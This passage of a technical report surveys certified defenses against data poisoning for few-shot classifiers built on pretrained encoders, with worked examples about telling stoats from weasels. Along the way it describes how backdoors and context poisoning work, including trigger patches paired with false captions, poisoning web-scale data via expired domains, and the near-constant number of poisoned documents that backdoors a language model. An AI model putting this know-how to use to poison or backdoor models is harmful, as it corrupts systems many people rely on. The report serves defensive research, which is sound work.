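Knowledge from pretraining can make a model less dependent on its examples. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested models on deciding whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with all the labels reversed. In-context learning did poorly at following the reversed labels, and fine-tuned models did much better. In-context learning's resistance to the new labels is a weakness if the user wants them, but it helps if an attacker supplied them. LeFCert's class names have a similar effect.

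This protection has limits. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models on prompts with eight examples that all had the same label, followed by an item whose correct label was different. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51–86% when the labels were shuffled.

Even true statements in a prompt can lead a model to a wrong answer. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" before a question about his best sport. Two repetitions made the smallest of three GPT-2 models answer "basketball", while the larger ones needed eight and eleven. In their theoretical analysis of linear transformers, deeper models are also more robust. Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth, but they tested a different attack. Their attacker could choose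 arbitrary examples, while Li and colleagues allowed only correctly labelled ones near the boundary between classes.

Average accuracy can hide these effects. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, gave TabPFN and TabICL 2,000 labelled records of network traffic. Relabelling attack traffic as benign in 10% of the records left both models more than 99% accurate. But when ten records, just 0.5% of the context, carried an artificial trigger pattern and a "benign" label, the models classified as benign 96% and almost 100% of the attack traffic that carried the same pattern. This backdoor attack also changes the query, so a certificate for the support set does not cover it. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that its most damaging context-poisoning attack lowered TabPFN's average score only from 0.854 to 0.828, but none of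 its context-poisoning attacks targeted individual predictions.

### Voting over separate models

Freezing the encoder is the simplest fix. The user loses whatever accuracy adapting the features would have gained, which may be a lot if the encoder separates the classes poorly. A user with trusted data from a related task can adapt the encoder on that data first and then freeze it. Using some of the suspect photographs for training and the rest for trimming is not enough, because the certificate would then cover only the photographs used for trimming.

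The user can also apply partition voting to the whole pipeline, with each classifier using a disjoint part of the data. The proof works for any classifier whose output depends only on its own part, including a fully fine-tuned network or an in-context learner. The warden could make five parts with one stoat and one weasel each, fine-tune a separate copy of the encoder on each part, and take the majority label. If all five classifiers agree, the vote again tolerates two replacements. But an Individual Attack with two replacements per class could corrupt four parts, so the guarantee against that attack is only one replacement per class, while FCert can sometimes certify two.

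The parts must share nothing that depends on the support set. A learning rate tuned on all ten photographs, or a common mean subtracted from their features, would let one bad photograph affect all five classifiers. The warden would also be fine-tuning each copy on only two photographs, and Wang and colleagues saw overfitting even with 25.

Voting is more practical with large tables. Alparslan's largest contexts had 2,400 rows, which a user could split by position into eleven parts of about 218. If TabPFN gives the same label with each part as its context, replacing any five rows cannot change the majority, whereas three copies in a single context flipped almost all predictions. Voting takes eleven runs instead of one and probably reduces accuracy somewhat, because each run uses fewer rows.

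### Bounding every training step

A third approach tracks the parameters through training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes an interval for each parameter that contains every value it could reach if an attacker replaced up to n training samples. If a test input gets the same label for every combination of parameters within the intervals, no such attack can change that label. An earlier version, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), includes applications to medical images and autonomous driving.

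Each training step moves every parameter slightly, in a direction given by the average gradient of a batch of samples. A poisoned sample could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so the method first clips every gradient to lie between −κ and κ. It then finds the highest possible average by replacing the n smallest gradients in the batch with κ, and the lowest by replacing the n largest with −κ.

Suppose a batch of five samples has the gradients −0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 for one parameter, with κ = 1 and n = 1. The clean average is 0.1. The highest possible average is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 1)/5 = 0.38 and the lowest is (−0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 1)/5 = −0.16. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter's interval is 0.054 wide after one step. In the next step, the genuine samples' gradients are uncertain too, because they depend on the parameters.

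The intervals therefore keep widening. For a batch of b samples and a learning rate α, each step adds at least 2αnκ/b to the width. If the warden trains on all ten photographs for 100 steps with α = 0.1, κ = 1 and n = 1, every interval ends up at least 2 wide, which is probably too wide to certify much. With 1,000 samples per batch, this minimum would be 0.02. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data.

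The bounds are also loose because they let the attacker replace different samples for each parameter. Computing exact bounds is NP-hard, so it is feasible only for small models. Computing the looser intervals usually increases training time by less than a factor of two. The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot influence the starting parameters, the order of the data, or settings such as the learning rate. It also applies only to training with clipped gradients, so a user can't add it to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

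### Attackers who watch the classifier learn

Most certificates assume that the attacker poisons a data set once, before training. If the data arrive gradually, an attacker can watch how the model changes and use that to choose the next sample. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) bound the damage such attackers can do and use the bounds to design more robust learning algorithms. Their work is meant for models that learn continually from the feedback of users who may not be trustworthy. They cite earlier work in which adaptive attackers were much more powerful than static ones.

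A simple filter shows how watching can help. Suppose the warden starts with five clean stoat photographs, accepts a new one only if it lies within a distance r of the current class mean, and then updates the mean. An attacker who keeps every photograph within r of the original mean can never move the mean by more than r. One who watches can place each photograph just inside the current limit, always in the same direction. The total movement is then

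r(1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + …),

which is 0.65r after five bad photographs and 2.2r after 45, and has no upper limit. If nobody else contributed, the attacker could calculate this path in advance. Watching becomes valuable when honest photographs arrive in between and move the mean unpredictably.

FCert has no such memory, so if the warden keeps the encoder frozen and applies FCert to the final ten photographs, the certificate covers every way of replacing up to T of them, including replacements that an attacker chose after seeing the others. The certificate still requires that no more than T photographs are bad, and a filter that drifts may let in more than the warden expects.

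Suppose the warden collects photographs adaptively, using the current classifier to decide which to request next, perhaps those that are hardest to classify. One bad photograph at the start can then change every later request, and the final set may differ in nine or ten places from the one the warden would have collected without the attack. A certificate for one replacement still guarantees that swapping the bad photograph for a genuine one would leave the label unchanged, but not that the warden would have got the same label if the attacker had never interfered.

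## One encoder under many tasks

Thousands of people may build classifiers on the same downloaded encoder. While the warden sorts stoats from weasels, somebody else may use the same version of CLIP to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. If nobody has tampered with the encoder and it stays frozen, sharing it does not weaken the certificates. The theorem of Wang and colleagues takes the encoder g as given, and its bounds contain only the distances from one test photograph to one support set, so the mushroom task cannot change them.

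The certificates also hold simultaneously. Suppose 1,000 users each certify one label against two replacements. If no support set contains more than two bad photographs, all 1,000 labels match those the clean sets would have given. If the certificates instead rely on random sampling and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about one of the 1,000 will be wrong. To have 99.9% confidence in all of them at once, each must hold with 99.9999% confidence. For the smoothed features of Lai and colleagues, this stricter requirement would raise the correction for sampling error in each distance from 0.12 to 0.17.

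But users who share an encoder also share its faults, and they often take their photographs from the same places.

### When the encoder itself is bad

An attacker who poisons the encoder's pretraining data doesn't need to change the support set. Even if all ten of the warden's photographs are genuine and correctly labelled, the classifier can still mislabel a test photograph. Limits on the number of replaced support samples therefore don't cover this attack.

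Wang and colleagues assume that a trusted company, such as OpenAI, Meta or Google, trained the encoder and that no third party has tampered with its parameters. They acknowledge that attackers have compromised encoders through pretraining data, but they argue that the known attacks matter little here. Targeted attacks change the features of only a few chosen inputs, whereas FCert's certified accuracy is measured over many test inputs. Untargeted attacks do broader damage but require control of the entire pretraining dataset. Wang and colleagues leave certificates for a compromised encoder to future work.

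Suppose a targeted attack changes the encoder's features for certain images and leaves all others as an honest encoder would have produced them. If it changes the features of 1% of the test photographs, certified accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. If it changes the features of two of the warden's support photographs but not those of the test photograph, only two distances change, as they would if the attacker had replaced those two photographs. A certificate for two replacements therefore covers this attack too, so FCert does protect against a little encoder poisoning.

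Training on poisoned data probably moves every feature vector slightly. If each of the other distances moves by at most η, then each bound on a class score moves by at most η, and the label stays the same if the two bounds are more than 2η apart. In the earlier example with ten distances, one replacement per class left the stoat median at no more than 0.6 and the weasel median at no less than 0.8. That label would also stay the same if each of the other distances moved by less than 0.1. The warden can't measure η without an encoder trained on clean data for comparison.

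The argument fails if the attack moves the test photograph's embedding, because all of its distances can change at once. Average accuracy is a reasonable measure for a survey of 10,000 camera-trap photographs, but not for someone who depends on a single label, since a targeted attacker would choose to change that label.

### How much poisoned data is enough

The early evidence on image encoders comes from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which added 1 to 512 poisoned examples to the training data of CLIP-style models. Each attack aimed to make the model misclassify one particular image. With 15 poisoned images among 15 million, 20% of attacks succeeded. A model trained on 15 million images was not much harder to poison than one trained on 3 million, so the number of poisoned images seemed to matter more than their share of the training data. The experiments covered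 classification by class name alone and linear probes fitted to 50,000 labelled images, far more than a few-shot user has.

A backdoor attack can affect any image to which the attacker adds a trigger. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) explains that the attacker pastes a small trigger patch onto random training images and pairs them with captions that name the wrong class. The encoder learns to associate the patch with that class, whatever else the image shows. In the 2021 experiments, with 0.01% of the training data poisoned, any two images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. For feature vectors of length 1, the trigger therefore reduces the distance between two images from 1.34 to 0.66. *CleanCLIP* (2023) found that images with the trigger cluster together, far from the clean versions of the same images.

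*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports that such attacks succeed almost 100% of the time with 0.01% of the data poisoned. That would be 40,000 of CLIP's 400 million pairs. An attacker could have controlled the same share of a web-scale dataset by buying expired domains. The attacker doesn't need to know what anyone will use the encoder for, since the trigger can work in any task that includes the target class.

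FCert's threat model excludes changes to the test photograph, which a backdoor requires. Wang and colleagues could therefore fairly reply that backdoors are outside FCert's scope, but a user whose test photographs come from strangers would still need protection against them.

Providers can screen their training data for poisoned images. Huang, Erfani and colleagues found that backdoored images have much sparser neighbourhoods in feature space than clean ones, and that standard outlier detectors find them easily. Screening about three million images took less than 15 minutes on four GPUs. The method isn't guaranteed to catch images designed to evade it. The warden can't use it either, because the encoder's training data isn't included in the download.

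The evidence from language models covers a wider range of dataset sizes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant, so the share needed fell by a factor of about 40. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. The CLIP results suggest a similar pattern, but they cover only a fivefold range of dataset sizes. Image encoders also learn from different data with a different objective, so it would be unwise to apply the language-model result to CLIP or DINOv2 without testing it.

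### Ten failures or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 tasks each have a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, about ten fail. If the only cause of failure is an encoder fault that affects every task, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail and a 99% chance that none does.

| | Independent failures | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 |
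| Chance of no failures | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 failures | less than 0.2% | 1% |

The warden has one task and faces the same risk in both columns. An agency that runs all 1,000 classifiers faces very different risks in the two columns, because it could cope with ten failures but not with a thousand.

Weak dependence matters too. If the failures of any two tasks have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures among n tasks is

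np(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where p is the chance that one task fails. With n = 1,000 and p = 1%, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 10.4.

A common cause also makes second opinions less valuable. The warden might ask a colleague to classify the same photograph with a separate support set. If the two classifiers fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01%, but if the only risk is a bad encoder that they both use, the chance is still 1%.

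The right-hand column is an extreme case. A targeted attack affects a few inputs, and a backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger. To make every task fail, an attacker would probably have to tamper with the encoder's parameters directly, for example by altering a copy and uploading it to a popular download site.

### One photograph in many support sets

Tasks can also fail together when the encoder has not been compromised. If 1,000 users all take the first five stoat photographs from the same image search, an attacker who gets three bad photographs into the top five controls the stoat median in all 1,000 tasks. With separate support sets, the attacker would need 3,000 bad photographs to do the same.

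Suppose an attacker poisons b photographs in a shared database, and no photograph appears in more than s support sets. The support sets then contain at most bs poisoned samples in total. Changing a label with a certified size of 2 takes at least three poisoned samples in its support set, so the attacker can change such labels in at most bs/3 tasks. With three poisoned photographs, this limit equals s, which is 1,000 if 1,000 tasks share the same support set, 20 if no photograph appears in more than 20 sets, and one if the sets don't overlap.

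Choosing photographs at random helps here too. Suppose the database holds 100 stoat photographs, three of them poisoned before anyone chooses, and each user draws five. The chance that a user draws all three is about 0.006%, so among 1,000 users the expected number who do is 0.06.

### One support set, many test photographs

Within one task, the attacker must use the same poisoned support set against every test photograph. LeFCert-C, the collective certificate of Lai and colleagues, therefore counts the labels at risk under each division of the replacements among the classes and reports the largest count. With five classes and up to four replacements, there are 126 divisions to check.

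The next table gives certified accuracy in 5-way 10-shot tasks with four replacements in total.

| Dataset | One test input at a time | Collective |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| tieredImageNet | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Cora | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| CiteSeer | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The gain is small when few labels are at risk. With one replacement on tieredImageNet, certified accuracy rises only from 0.96 to 0.97. The extra computation is modest, increasing the time on that dataset from 2.7 to 6.4 seconds.

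A collective certificate guarantees how many labels will stay correct, but not which ones. On tieredImageNet, at least 85% of the labels will still be correct after any attack with four replacements, and 71% are also guaranteed individually. The other 14 percentage points could come from different photographs under different attacks, so they don't help a user who acts on one particular label.

The bound could probably be tighter. The published algorithm tests each rival class as if it had received every replacement not placed in the test input's own class, even when the division being checked puts some of them in other rival classes. Using each rival's actual number would still be valid and might certify more labels. With five replacements, even the collective figure is zero on all four datasets.

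LeFCert-C covers one task with one support set, so it gives no guarantee for an attacker who divides replacements among several tasks. If the support sets don't overlap, there is a natural extension. Let F₁(t) be the largest number of labels that t replacements can change in the first task, and define F₂(t) in the same way for the second. The most damage that T replacements can do in both tasks is then the largest value of

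F₁(t) + F₂(T − t), for t from 0 to T.

Suppose one replacement can change at most two labels in the first task and four in the second, while two replacements can change at most five in either task. An attacker with two replacements in total does best by using one in each task, which changes at most six labels. Adding the two separate worst cases would give ten. The same calculation extends to more tasks by adding them one at a time, with LeFCert-C's counts as upper limits. It fails if the tasks share photographs, because one replacement can then count in several tasks.

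### Photographs, tasks and encoders

A system's tolerance depends on whether we count bad photographs, bad tasks or bad encoders. Suppose five wardens have five stoat photographs each and want a joint stoat score for a test photograph. Each warden computes a median distance, and the group takes the median of the five results. An attacker must control three wardens' medians to control the final median, and each warden's median takes three bad photographs to control. Nine well-placed bad photographs out of 25 are therefore enough, while a single median of all 25 distances would require 13.

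The median of medians can, however, survive 16 bad photographs if they fall in harmless places. For example, all the photographs from two wardens (ten in total) can be bad, along with two from each of the other three. Eight is the most that the system is guaranteed to tolerate, and it can never tolerate more than 16, so it would be wrong to say that it "tolerates 36%".

If each photograph is bad with probability 10%, independently of the others, the attacker controls the median of medians in about one case in 160,000, compared with one in six million for the single median. If instead each warden's whole set is either good or bad, both methods fail 0.86% of the time. The median of medians therefore protects less against scattered bad photographs and does better only when a few wardens have mostly bad sets.

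Each further level of grouping reduces the worst-case tolerance. With three levels of five, an attacker needs only 27 bad values out of 125, or 22%.

The warden uses only one encoder, so the one-half ceiling on bad encoders is zero, and a single bad encoder can ruin everything built on it. With three encoders, the ceiling is one. The warden could run FCert separately with CLIP, DINOv2 and a third encoder, and take the majority label. If all three runs return "stoat" and each certifies the label against two replaced photographs, the majority label survives one completely compromised encoder and two bad photographs at the same time, because the runs with the other two encoders still return "stoat".

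This requires at least two of the encoders to be uncompromised, which is less certain if all three were trained on data from the same websites. CLIP and DINOv2 are a fairly good pair because the attacks on CLIP described above work through false captions, while DINOv2 was trained on images alone.

### Learning shared features from bad tasks

So far this report has treated the encoder as something users download. Statisticians have also studied how to learn a shared model from many tasks when some of them are bad, meaning that their entire datasets may be arbitrary.

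Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, start with m tasks that each estimate one mean from n samples. They choose an estimate θⱼ for each task and a common centre θ to minimise

Σⱼ [ fⱼ(θⱼ) + λ|θⱼ − θ| ],

where fⱼ(θⱼ) is half the average squared distance from θⱼ to the samples in task j. The second term pulls the tasks towards each other, and λ sets the strength of the pull. They prove that the common centre is one of Huber's robust estimators applied to the task means, and that each θⱼ lies within λ of its own task's mean, whatever the other tasks contain.

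For example, let the task means be 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, with λ = 0.5. Pooling all the data gives 20.8 for every task. Duan and Wang's method gives 1.125 for the four good tasks and 99.5 for the bad one. The bad task still raises the estimate for the good tasks above 1.0, the average of their means, but increasing its mean from 100 to a million would not raise that estimate further.

They assume that the tasks' datasets are independent and that the true means of all but a share ε of the tasks lie within δ of some common value. If the samples have a standard deviation of 1, the error in every good task is then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

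1/√(mn) + min(δ, 1/√n) + ε/√n.

The last term is the error that the bad tasks can add, and it grows gradually with their share. For more general models, the theorem requires ε to be below an unspecified constant. The guarantee is also weak for tiny datasets. With 1,000 tasks and five samples each, the λ in the theorem for means is at least 11 standard deviations, so the bound on how far the other tasks can move an estimate is too loose to be useful.

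*Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (Tian, Gu and Feng, 2023) studies a model closer to a shared encoder. Each task predicts a number from p features, and the coefficients of a good task have the form Aθ. The matrix A is like a linear encoder, picking out r directions in feature space that are nearly the same for all good tasks. Each task has its own θ, which is like the weights of a probe on top of that encoder.

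One of the two methods fits a coefficient vector to each task separately, shortens the unusually long ones, and finds the r strongest directions among all the vectors. It then refits each task using those directions, but lets the result depart from them if they fit the task's own data poorly. If the good tasks have similar signal strengths, the theorem holds when the share of bad tasks is at most a small constant divided by r. For the other method, the limit is a small constant divided by r^(3/2).

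The method becomes more fragile as the number of directions grows, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 100 good tasks have coefficient vectors of length 1, spread evenly over ten directions, so that each direction has a total strength of 10, measured by squared length. If eleven bad tasks all use the same false direction, its strength is 11. A method that keeps the ten strongest directions will then keep the false one and lose a true one, even though about 10% of the tasks are bad.

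Because of the last step, each good task does about as well as it would have done alone, even if the shared directions are wrong. But the theorem requires more samples per task than features, and the good tasks must together use all r directions. The warden has ten photographs and several hundred features, which falls far short of the first condition. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026) relaxes another common assumption, that each task's features vary enough in every direction.

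### More than half the tasks can be bad

*Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (Huang, Feng and Ying, 2025) changes one step of this approach. It keeps every direction whose strength exceeds a threshold based on the noise, rather than exactly r directions. In the example above, the method would keep all eleven directions if the threshold was low enough. The paper's theorem allows any share of bad tasks below 100%.

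In one simulation, they used ten true directions, ten false ones, and 100 tasks with 150 samples and 80 features each. Their method beat separate regressions at every share of bad tasks from 0 to 80%. The method of Tian and colleagues did about as well as separate regressions, but without its protective last step it became much worse than them once about 10% of the tasks were bad.

This is consistent with the one-half ceiling, which applies to an estimator that must return a single answer when good and bad data look equally plausible. Huang, Feng and Ying's method can keep both the true directions and the false ones, and each good task's own clean data then determine which are used for that task. As with LeFCert's class names, the extra tolerance comes from information that the attacker cannot change.

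Keeping false directions gives each task more coefficients to estimate. The method beats separate regressions only if the bad tasks are few compared with the number of features, or if they share a small number of false directions. If 80 bad tasks each used a different direction in an 80-dimensional feature space, sharing would help little.

*Robust Multi-Task Learning for Principal Component Analysis* (2026) also tests outlier fractions above one half, in a simulation with 20 related tasks and up to 25 outlier tasks. The error from pooled analysis rose sharply as outliers were added, while the robust method stayed more accurate than analysing each task separately. The outlier tasks were random, though, and an attacker could do more damage by coordinating them.

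All these results measure contamination by the number of bad tasks, so an attacker can do more damage with the same number of bad samples by spreading them across many tasks. In Huang, Feng and Ying's simulation, one bad sample in each of the 100 tasks would be only 0.7% of the data, but every task would count as bad, and a single extreme sample can ruin a least-squares fit. Fitting each task robustly would help, but the tolerances would multiply as they do for the median of medians. If ruining a task's fit took half of its samples and ruining the shared directions took a tenth of the tasks, an attacker could ruin the shared directions by corrupting 5% of all the samples.

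These theorems bound estimation errors with high probability when the clean data are random, but they don't certify any labels. If the warden and nineteen colleagues used such a method to learn their features together, they would lose FCert's certificates, as they would by fine-tuning. Unlike with fine-tuning, a bad photograph in one colleague's set could also change the distances in everyone else's.
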